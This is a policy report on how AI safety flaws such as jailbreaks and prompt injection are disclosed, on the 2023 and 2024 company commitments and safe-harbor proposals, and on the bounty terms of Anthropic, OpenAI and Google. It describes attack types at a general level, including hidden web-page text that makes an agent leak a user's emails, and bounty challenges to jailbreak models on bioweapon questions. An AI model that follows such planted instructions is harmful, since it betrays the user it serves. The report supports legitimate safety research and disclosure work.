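# Disclosing AI safety findings: company commitments, legal duties, and who sets the terms of bug bounties

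## What a safety finding is and what a rule about it can require

A safety finding is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can cause harm or help someone else cause it. It may be a transcript in which a chatbot explains something its maker meant it to refuse, or a log of an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, breaking into a system it should not have accessed. In some places, statutes partly determine who is told of the finding, whether the finder may publish it and whether the finder is paid. Companies decide much of the rest by contract or public promise.

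Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security, where finders and software makers have argued over the same issues for decades. It fits AI only roughly. A programmer can usually fix a software bug once someone points it out, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suspects that no developer can yet build a model that resists every attempt to bypass its safeguards. If that is right, people will keep finding ways to bypass them, however diligent developers are.

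### Flaws, incidents and jailbreaks

The broadest word for a problem in an AI system is "flaw". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report such problems, defines it as any conditions or behavior that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. A flaw need not have hurt anyone, while an incident is an event in which harm has happened. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, makes the same distinction. Its definition of an incident, set out in *Name it to tame it*, covers events in which an AI system leads directly or indirectly to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to one of these a "hazard". With advanced AI, "incident" also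 includes a loss of control, when a system acts outside the limits its developer set, whether or not it did any damage.

A law that requires companies to report incidents can still let them keep even a serious flaw secret until someone exploits it.

The flaw that comes up most often is the jailbreak. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a prompt crafted to bypass a system's safeguards and draw out material the system would normally refuse to give. Some jailbreaks depend on the details of one question. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* defines a universal jailbreak as a general technique that works reliably across a wide range of prompts and scenarios. Companies worry more about universal jailbreaks because a single one can give access to most of what a safeguard was meant to block.

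The severity of a jailbreak is a matter of judgement. In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, and observed that the field had no agreed way to describe severity. The draft scores four things: the technique's breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could get hold of it. On the last measure, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. Publishing a jailbreak therefore raises its severity score. This is a reasonable way to think about risk, but it is also convenient for a company that would rather its finders stayed quiet.

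### Where findings come from and who hears of them

Safety findings need different rules depending on whether they come from the developer's own testing or from an outsider's report. When a company's staff find a flaw, the company holds the evidence and nobody else may know the flaw exists, so a rule has to make the company disclose it. When a customer, an academic or a hobbyist finds one, the company may not want to hear about it, so a rule has to make the company consider the report and stop it from punishing the person who sent it.

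From either starting point, the finding can reach the company, a regulator or the public. The standard practice among security researchers is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first reports the flaw privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix it. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, guidance from a center at Carnegie Mellon University that mediates between finders and software makers, also includes other firms using the faulty component, coordinating bodies and the people who run the product. CERT/CC no longer favors the older name, "responsible disclosure", because makers call it irresponsible to publish before a fix exists and finders call it irresponsible to take so long over the fix. The remaining disputes are mostly about when to disclose, how much detail to give and who should get it.

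Publication can also be partial. Maple and colleagues published the results of their jailbreak tests but withheld the prompts, templates and code, which they keep for authorized auditors and trusted researchers.

AI poses a further difficulty because the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. Longpre and colleagues compared twelve channels for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security agencies and public databases. Three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organizations. The reporting forms had between four and about twenty compulsory fields. Many AI researchers the team spoke to did not know the channels existed. The team also saw little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or pass them to competitors, so a finder who wants every affected company to know has to write to each one. The team's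 remedy is a single form that can send one report to many recipients.

Findings that a model produces sexual images of children fit none of these arrangements well. Possessing or sending the evidence may be a crime, and few of the channels gave finders any guidance about this.

### Four separate duties

A rule about safety findings can require a company to receive and answer reports, disclose findings to a regulator or the public, let finders publish, and pay them. These duties are separate, so a lawmaker can impose one without the others.

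The clearest demonstration is *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued in September 2020. It binds most federal agencies in the executive branch, not companies. Each agency had to publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which states how outsiders may report flaws and how the agency will respond. The policy has to accept anonymous reports and state when a finder can expect an acknowledgement. The agency also has to set target times for assessing reports and fixing flaws. The policy must state its scope, meaning the systems on which the agency authorizes testing. An agency could start with a single system and choose how quickly to add others, but the government set the final scope, which had to include every system the agency had on the internet within two years.

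CISA's directive also requires agencies to tell CISA immediately when they learn of a new flaw in commercial software that probably affects others. Every quarter, they must report figures such as the number of valid flaws still open after 90 days. The directive does not require agencies to inform the public.

CISA protects a finder's freedom to publish more than many companies do. Under its rules, an agency may ask a finder to wait for a "reasonably time-limited response period" but may not otherwise try to restrict what the finder tells others. Companies that do restrict disclosure usually use a non-disclosure agreement, a contract that forbids the finder to reveal the information it covers. Anthropic, for example, requires one from everyone who joins its model safety program, and the agreement covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed.

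Freedom to publish is of little use to researchers who expect to be sued. A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from the consequences of their testing. CISA's directive requires agencies to promise not to pursue legal action against people who make a good-faith effort to follow the policy. In the private sector, the promise usually comes from the company whose system is being tested. HackerOne, which runs reporting programs for other companies, provides standard wording called *Safe Harbor*, in which a company states that it authorizes good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. One version covers conventional security research and another covers AI research, which HackerOne (2026) announced in January. A company can adopt either version without adding to the systems it allows researchers to test.

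AI researchers have to worry about account bans as well as lawsuits. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argued that companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban the people who do it. A researcher without an account has little left to test, so a safe harbor that covers only lawsuits omits a serious penalty that companies can easily impose.

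Governments can provide part of the protection themselves. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would stop charging good-faith security researchers under the main federal anti-hacking law, as CyberScoop reported. This policy does not stop a company from suing them. Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its criminal law in December 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Portugal Revises Cybercrime Law to Protect Security Researchers*, the exemption applies only under certain conditions, including that the researcher did not act for economic advantage.

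A bug bounty is a program in which a company pays outsiders for reports of flaws that meet its terms. CISA considered bounties and declined to require them. It accepted that a reward may attract people who would not otherwise look for flaws, but noted that it may also bring in more low-quality reports. It advised agencies to consider stating that finders will not be paid. The company offering a bounty normally sets its scope, which determines which flaws can earn a reward. Bounty platforms advise on payments, but each company sets its own. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies, recommends minimum payments from $200 for a minor flaw in an AI system to $5,000 for a critical one.

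So federal agencies must respond to people who report flaws, report to CISA and let finders publish, but they don't have to pay anyone. A legislature could also require AI developers to report serious incidents to a state office without giving outsiders anywhere to send their own reports.

### Promises, contracts and statutes

The same duty can appear in a voluntary commitment, a contract or a statute, and its strength depends heavily on which.

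A company writes its own voluntary commitments and can change them. The best-known set dates from 2023, when the White House secured eight commitments from fifteen AI companies. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several systems of AI governance, says the leading laboratories have invested more in safety than any law required. It also ranks their commitments as the weakest design in its sample, partly because the laboratories revise them on their own and partly because when one laboratory retreats, the others have a commercial reason to follow.

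A contract needs two parties, and in principle neither can change it alone. In a bounty program, though, the company writes the terms and the finder either accepts them or stays out, so there is little bargaining. Either side can sue over a breach, but members of the public who would have wanted to know about the flaw generally cannot. Unlike a company's own promise, a contract also binds the finder, so a company can use a bounty to pay for silence as well as information.

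Legislatures write statutes, and only legislatures can amend them. A public authority usually enforces them with a penalty. Companies may lobby over the text but cannot drop a duty when it becomes awkward. Statutes and voluntary standards sometimes overlap, though. Future of Privacy Forum's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how Colorado, Texas, California, New York and Montana have each written voluntary AI standards into law in a different way, so the legal effect of following the same framework varies by state.

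A public promise can have some legal force even without such a law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business conduct. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* summarizes the test as whether a material statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary* applied this to the White House commitments within days of the first signing. It noted that the FTC had already pursued companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programs on data transfers and advertising, and that the agency looks at the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported that the FTC has told companies that sell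 access to AI models to keep their commitments to customers, however and wherever they made them.

State attorneys general have nearly identical powers, and some are now using them. California sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November 2026 and accused it of deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) quotes the attorney general's allegation that the company had "endangered the public". Arizona has also sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT, according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. These are allegations, and they concern safety claims in general rather than a promise about handling reports.

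Deception law punishes a company when its actions don't match what it tells people, so a company that promises little runs little risk of violating it. Kelley Drye conceded that many of the White House commitments were vague and that most of the FTC's privacy cases had ended in settlements. A regulator might use deception law to hold a company to a reporting policy it has published, but could not easily use it to make a company adopt one.

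### An invented finding

Suppose Dana, a chemist who pays for a chatbot, finds a universal jailbreak. It has harmed nobody so far, so it is a flaw rather than an incident, and a law that covers only incidents does not apply to it.

If the company has a disclosure policy, Dana knows where to write and roughly when to expect an answer, but the company can change that policy next month. If it ignores her while still advertising that it answers every report, a regulator might call the advertisement deceptive, but that would not get Dana an answer.

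If she had instead joined the company's bounty program before she began, she would have a contract and might earn a reward if the jailbreak were in scope and the company's graders rated it highly enough. She might also have signed a non-disclosure agreement. If the technique also worked on two rival chatbots, that agreement could prevent her from warning their makers. Outside the program, she could warn anyone, but she would be unpaid, with whatever protection the company's safe harbor offers and some risk of losing her account.

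Under a statute modelled on CISA's directive, the company would have to answer her, could not sue her for good-faith testing and could ask her to keep quiet only for a limited time, but it would not have to pay her. A statute that required only payment would leave her better off, but other people might not learn what she found.

Suppose the company's own testers had found the same jailbreak a week before Dana did. Her report might earn nothing, since bounties commonly reward only new findings. If Dana had never looked for the flaw, no reporting address, safe harbor or bounty would have revealed it outside the company. Only a duty on the company to tell a regulator or the public could have done that.

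## The 2023 White House commitments on outside reporting

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The fourth commitment concerned outsiders who find flaws in the companies' AI systems, but the companies promised very little about how they would treat those people.

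### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out the commitment in a heading and two sentences. The companies acknowledged that their systems may still have weaknesses after thorough testing. They promised either to reward outsiders, through bounties, contests or prizes, for the "responsible disclosure" of flaws that could include unsafe behavior, or to extend the bug bounties they already ran to cover their AI systems.

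The "or" lets a company choose the second option, which, unlike the first, does not mention unsafe behavior. A company that already paid for reports of conventional security holes could add its chatbot to the list of eligible products, go on paying only for security holes and not for jailbreaks like Dana's, and reasonably claim to have kept its promise.

The July commitments were also narrow in scope because they applied only to generative models more powerful than any already on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. When the companies signed, they covered no product the public could use. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the White House changed the scope for the September group to models more powerful than the best one each company had already produced.

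The companies named no minimum payment, so any prize, however small, would have met the commitment. They set no deadline for answering a report or fixing a flaw, although the White House praised reporting mechanisms that get problems "found and fixed quickly" in its fact sheet *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The only guidance on publication was the disputed phrase "responsible disclosure", which a company could take as permission to ask for silence indefinitely. No company promised not to sue finders or close their accounts. CISA had settled most of these points for federal agencies almost three years earlier, so the drafters had a model to follow.

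An Associated Press report, which PBS published as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), noted that the commitments also did not specify who would hold the companies accountable.

### What Seoul added

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed, as the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* records. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The newcomers included xAI, the French company Mistral, and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now called Z.ai. Four more companies joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

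The Seoul text is even less detailed on outside reporting than the 2023 one. The companies affirmed that they would "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities", but dropped the references to bounties, contests and prizes. AGORA's database of AI policy documents has the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

The new commitments covered what companies disclose themselves. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks and at what point it would consider them intolerable. Each also agreed to be publicly transparent about how it carries out the framework, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in assessing its models. Companies may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society.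 They said they should still share such details with trusted parties, such as their home governments.

This is a promise to describe a process, so a company could publish an excellent framework without ever revealing a particular jailbreak. In practice, the company would also decide for itself whether the exception applied. But the framework promise was at least specific enough for anyone to check, and METR counted twelve companies that had published a framework by 2025.

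### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed check on the White House list. It breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' wording, and scores companies on evidence they had published themselves by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cutoff.

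The sixteen companies averaged 34% on outside reporting, and eight of them scored zero. Only the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, had a lower average.

The 34% figure is a little harsh because the researchers scored each half of the "or" as a separate indicator. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta each received only 50% for choosing one option, as the text allowed. On a literal reading, eight companies kept the promise and eight showed no sign of having done so, a compliance rate of 50%.

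In other respects the scoring was generous. A company could earn full marks for having a program, regardless of how much it paid, how slowly its staff replied or what it forbade finders to publish. Anthropic received both points even though its program was invitation-only. The researchers did reject some claims. Salesforce said its bug bounty encouraged outside discovery, but it received no points because it had not specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. Scale AI had offered prizes for difficult exam questions to put to AI models, not for finding flaws in its own models.

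The companies never promised to publish evidence of compliance, so some may have done more than the researchers could see. This is a fair objection for model weights, where secrecy can improve security, but a much weaker one for outside reporting, because an unpublicized bounty will attract few reports.

All seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored something for outside reporting, but only Adobe did among the nine later signatories. The researchers suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies would have done anyway. Reporting what their models can do, which is also good marketing, was the only indicator that all sixteen companies met by their own efforts.

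In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, examined the narrower question of what kind of bounty, if any, seven developers offered. Four of these developers also appear in the White House study, and the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

| Company | Score for outside reporting, end of 2024 | What the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 |
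|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | Paid for universal jailbreaks |
| OpenAI | 100% | One-off early access for safety testers, with no payment announced |
| Google | 50% | Accepted several kinds of attack on models but excluded jailbreaks |
| Meta | 50% | Limited its bounties to privacy and security |

The institute found no bounty at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu. DeepSeek had not signed either list, but xAI and Zhipu had both promised in Seoul to encourage outside reporting. A bounty is only one way to do that, but the institute credited just one of the seven developers with paying for the sort of finding Dana has.

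There has been some progress since. The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) credits Meta for bounties that cover catastrophic risks. The index still includes an indicator for bounties, but its panel of seven experts grades broad areas of safety, so bounties receive no grade of their own. None of the nine companies got more than a C+ for risk assessment, the area that includes bounties.

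### What a researcher risks

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the main developers' rules and found that at least five of the seven original White House signatories had terms of service that banned jailbreaking or similar tests. The companies had these bans while they were promising to reward outsiders for finding flaws. A company lists forbidden uses in a usage policy, and its terms of service make any breach of that policy a breach of contract, so it can close the user's account or go to court.

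Some companies had safe harbors, but mostly for conventional security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account. Anthropic and Meta also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This gives researchers little protection, because the company most embarrassed by a finding also judges the researcher who made it.

Account bans were the more immediate threat. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers, but described one case in which an artist showed that Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. The company repeatedly suspended his account without warning. He lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and Midjourney's blocks on payment cards and email addresses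 made it hard to open a new account.

The team also said that some researchers picked milder attacks to study, delayed publication or told only their friends what they had found. Many preferred Meta's Llama models, which they could download and test on their own computers without risking the loss of an account. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the team and its colleagues, so it cannot show how common the problem was. It also leaves out anyone who was too worried to start this research, so it may understate the problem.

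Two American laws add to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds their authorized access. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits against people who get around technical protections on copyrighted works. Some violations of either law can also lead to criminal charges. Neither law was written with chatbots in mind, and it is unclear whether typing a clever prompt violates either of them, so a researcher might have to pay a lawyer to find out. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's testing of its models amounted to hacking.

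Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from section 1201 of the copyright law, and in the 2024 round researchers asked for one covering work on AI safety and trustworthiness. Klyman and colleagues, Senator Mark Warner and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request, but the government refused it in October 2024. The Copyright Office thought the obstacles researchers had described came largely from the companies' terms and account controls rather than from section 1201. This view has some merit. Klyman and colleagues had themselves warned that an exemption would not be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the computer-misuse law. After the refusal, researchers still depended on the companies' goodwill.

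### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues had proposed a way for the companies to fix most of this themselves, with two more voluntary commitments.

The first was a legal safe harbor. A company would promise not to bring copyright claims over good-faith testing, to treat the testing as authorized under the computer-misuse law, and to waive any conflicting terms of service. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith. In return, the researcher would follow the company's disclosure policy, respect other people's privacy, and keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Criminal law would still apply, because no company can promise immunity from prosecution.

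The second was a technical safe harbor, which would protect researchers' accounts. This is harder to design, because a researcher testing a jailbreak and a criminal using one may type the same thing. Longpre and colleagues suggested two solutions. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, an arrangement that Meta already had with the University of Michigan for social media data. Alternatively, a company could block accounts as usual but offer a transparent appeal, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore the accounts of people who were doing research. The team acknowledged that under the first approach, a company could choose only a few friendly partners.

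The main objection to both is that bad actors would pose as researchers. The team replied that protection would depend on conduct, which a court or reviewer could examine afterwards, so someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm would gain nothing by claiming to be a scientist. This reply is persuasive for lawsuits but less so for accounts, because an attacker who isn't blocked quickly can do damage that a later review can't undo.

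More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support. Companies have responded unevenly. After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbor to research on model vulnerabilities and academic work on model safety, although the limits of the protection remained unclear. Anthropic had an address for jailbreak reports by August 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), alongside its private bounties and a disclosure policy for security flaws. Any company can adopt the legal half of the proposal by using HackerOne's standard wording for AI research. None of these steps creates the independent review of account bans proposed in the technical half.

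This may be because, as Klyman and colleagues reported, several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until a government compelled them to. By June 2024 the team was asking Congress to create a statutory safe harbor and to expand a Defense Department AI bounty program that covered security flaws but not unsafe behavior.

### Is a voluntary promise better than nothing?

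Speed is one reasonable argument for voluntary commitments. The first seven companies signed less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Congress would not have legislated that quickly. But by the end of 2024, more than fifteen months after another eight companies signed in September 2023, seven of those eight had shown no progress on outside reporting.

Defenders also value flexibility. When the Seoul commitments came out, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised them for leaving room to change as the technology did, and OpenAI's Anna Makanju welcomed the emphasis on refining methods alongside the science. This is a good argument for leaving the details of a risk assessment open, since nobody knew in 2023 what the best tests would be, but not for omitting a deadline for replying to outside reports. Security teams had been answering such reports for decades, and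 companies could have promised an acknowledgement within a week without knowing anything about future models. Here, flexibility mostly allowed companies to count programs toward the commitment even when those programs excluded the most relevant findings.

The best argument for the commitments is that legislators can more easily require something that companies have already agreed is reasonable. The White House called its list "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agreed in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that it was a valuable first step, but insisted that binding rules had to follow. Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, made a similar point about Seoul. On outside reporting, though, the companies agreed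 to so little that a legislator who copied their wording would still have to add the scope, the deadlines and the protection for finders.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its models became too dangerous, and the Future of Life Institute has urged it to reverse that decision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the voluntary system had begun to weaken before governments had a durable replacement. The 2023 commitment on outside reporting has fared better, at least on paper. It remained in place after President Trump revoked the Biden administration's executive order on AI in January 2025. Companies have little reason to withdraw from it because keeping it takes little effort.

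## The safety bounties of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Google took the less demanding of the two options in the White House commitment. In October 2023, it extended its existing bug bounty to AI-specific flaws and presented this as part of keeping its promise (Google, 2023). Anthropic and OpenAI have since created separate bounties for safety flaws. For a universal jailbreak that gets a model to help with biological weapons, Anthropic pays up to $35,000 under its 2026 terms, and OpenAI has offered $50,000 since July 2026. Google pays nothing for such a jailbreak, but it lets people publish the findings it pays them for, while Anthropic and OpenAI require everyone who joins their jailbreak bounties to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

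### Which flaws qualify

Anthropic has narrowed the scope of its bounty each time it has raised the maximum payment. In August 2024, Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced payments of up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. By May 2025, the maximum was $25,000 and cybersecurity was no longer on the list (Anthropic, 2025). The current terms offer up to $35,000 but cover only biological threats, so a jailbreak that works only for chemical weapons no longer qualifies.

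The system under test has also changed. In 2024 and in the May 2025 round, participants attacked safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released, so a successful attack endangered nobody. The current bounty mainly covers the Constitutional Classifiers, which protect models already in public use by screening conversations with Claude against a written list of principles about what to allow.

Anthropic accepts more kinds of finding than it offers to pay for. Anyone can report a biology-related universal jailbreak through the form on its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page, which does not mention payment. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, also without mentioning payment. The channel covers Claude Fable 5, released that June. Anthropic also runs a public bounty for conventional security holes, but that program excludes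 jailbreaks.

When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it refused to pay for safety flaws and asked researchers to report them through a separate form. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted OpenAI's explanation that such flaws "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". OpenAI later made an exception for biology and chemistry. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of ChatGPT agent. Later rounds covered GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and the 2026 rounds dropped chemistry.

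In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public Safety Bug Bounty, which mostly concerns agents. It covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text that an AI system reads and follows as if it came from its user. For example, hidden instructions on a web page might make someone's agent send that person's private emails to the attacker. OpenAI will also consider reports of agents taking other harmful actions, models revealing proprietary information about their reasoning, and ways to get around account restrictions.

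OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from this program and refers people who find them to its private bounties. The exclusion covers jailbreaks with serious consequences as well as minor ones like OpenAI's example, which makes a model use rude language or repeat something a search engine would easily find. The only possible exception is a clause under which OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they offer a direct path to user harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to fix them. A universal jailbreak might offer a direct path to harm but have no specific fix.

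Google's bounty is broader than OpenAI's in some respects but no more open to jailbreak reports. In October 2025 Google moved its AI rewards into a dedicated program. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, meaning cases where a model's behavior departs from what its developers intended. Google still pays for injections that cause a security problem, such as an agent leaking private data or taking an unauthorized action, and for attacks that steal a model's parameters. It asks people to report objectionable content through the feedback buttons in its products.

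Two Google employees explained why the company leaves jailbreaks out. In Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, they gave three reasons:

- A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, so its impact on users is hard to judge.
- Google pays the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are really the same one.
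- A model may have an infinite number of possible jailbreaks, and fixing them all may be impossible.

The first reason holds for a chatbot that swears at a user who asked it to, but it is weak for biological weapons, which endanger people outside the conversation. The second is a real administrative problem, since two prompts with no words in common may exploit the same weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly avoided it by testing whether a jailbreak works across a fixed set of questions. In its earlier rounds, OpenAI also limited the full prize to the first success.

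Anthropic largely accepts the third reason, but pays for jailbreaks anyway because it wants to find the major ones before criminals do. A bounty can help with that even if there are always more jailbreaks to find. Google's reasons therefore justify excluding most jailbreaks, but not the few that would be most dangerous. Brown and Jaycox acknowledged that outside researchers kept asking Google to include jailbreaks. They did not promise this, but said Google planned to give some researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

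### Who may take part and what they must prove

Google's AI program and OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty are public, but Anthropic and OpenAI restrict who can join their jailbreak bounties. Anthropic accepts applications at any time, but applicants must wait for an invitation through HackerOne. In 2025 it wanted people with experience testing AI systems or demonstrated skill at jailbreaking them, and said a small group let it give participants timely feedback. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and a summary of relevant experience, and requires an existing ChatGPT account. It also invites people from its list of trusted testers.

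Joining a safety bounty program gives researchers permission to test as well as a chance of payment. Anthropic gives participants free access to a copy of its latest model and its safeguards, which they may use only for authorized testing. An ordinary account doesn't include permission for this testing.

Participants then have to pass a test that the company wrote. One of the clearest is in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which asked researchers to find a single prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. Each attempt had to start from a clean chat, so researchers could not build up to the questions over a long conversation, and it had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation system. The program offered $25,000 to the first person to do this and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts.

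By April 2026 OpenAI had cut the number of questions to five and dropped the $10,000 prize. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) covered the model only in Codex Desktop, the company's coding application, so a researcher who jailbroke GPT-5.5 on the ChatGPT website would have been out of scope.

Anthropic also tests jailbreaks against a set of harmful biology questions that it shows only to accepted participants. Staff grade the answers for detail and accuracy and award money on a sliding scale. This is more lenient than OpenAI's test in one respect, because a jailbreak that draws out four good answers and one vague one might still earn something, even without a separate rule for partial success. The payment is also harder to predict, since Anthropic does not publish the scale and the $35,000 is only the maximum.

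A fixed question set prevents participants from claiming a jailbreak is universal after trying three easy questions, and it saves staff from arguing with each claimant about what counts as dangerous. The company also has good reason to keep the questions secret, since a list of the most useful things to ask about biological weapons is itself a hazard. But outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are a fair test, or whether a company has made them harder from one round to the next.

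### What the companies pay and who decides

Anthropic more than doubled its top payment between August 2024 and 2026. OpenAI kept its top biology prize at $25,000 for three rounds. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the biology bounty a permanent private program and raised the reward to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. GPT-5.5 went out of scope on July 27, so anyone who had spent the spring working on it had 18 days to win the larger prize before having to start again on a new model.

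The Safety Bug Bounty pays much less. The maximum is $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible problem reported with clear suggestions for fixing it, according to SecurityWeek. In March 2025, OpenAI raised its maximum for conventional security flaws from $20,000 to $100,000, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bounty without changing that ceiling. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. An ordinary critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Bonuses for well-written reports and for loyalty can bring the total to $172,000. OpenAI applied the new ranges to reports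 it had not yet paid for and promised to pay the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days.

An outsider who breaks into OpenAI's systems can earn more than three times as much as one who gets its best model to explain how to make a biological weapon, and about 23 times as much as one who hijacks a customer's agent. The comparison is a little unfair, because the $172,000 maximum for a break-in requires an exceptional flaw and every available bonus, and breaking into a company's servers may take more skill than writing a prompt. Still, the order of the payments is consistent with OpenAI paying most for flaws that threaten the company itself.

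Google pays up to $20,000 for a report of an AI flaw, or up to $30,000 if the report is outstanding, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. When that article appeared, Google had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws. Ten months earlier, Brown and Jaycox had put the total at just over $50,000. If both figures count the same things, Google paid almost nine-tenths of the money in those ten months.

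Maximum payments are a poor guide to what finders usually receive. Soon after the Safety Bug Bounty opened, Quinn reported for the news site Digit that OpenAI's security bounty had made 417 awards, averaging $590.95. The advertised maximum at the time was $100,000.

Each company decides whether a finder has earned its reward. Anthropic pays for jailbreaks that reveal substantial harmful information according to its "sole criteria and discretion". OpenAI decides whether to make a smaller award for a partial success, and has the same discretion over payments in its Safety Bug Bounty. A single Google panel reviews reports and compares the rewards for security flaws with those for abuse. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reported that the panel pays whichever is higher.

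### What finders may publish

Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement allows participants to reveal that the program exists and that they belong to it. Without permission, they may not reveal the questions, details of the safeguards or models, who else is taking part, or any jailbreak. Anthropic may use, store, share and publish everything participants submit, indefinitely and without owing them anything more. It could therefore publish a researcher's jailbreak in a paper while she remained unable to discuss it.

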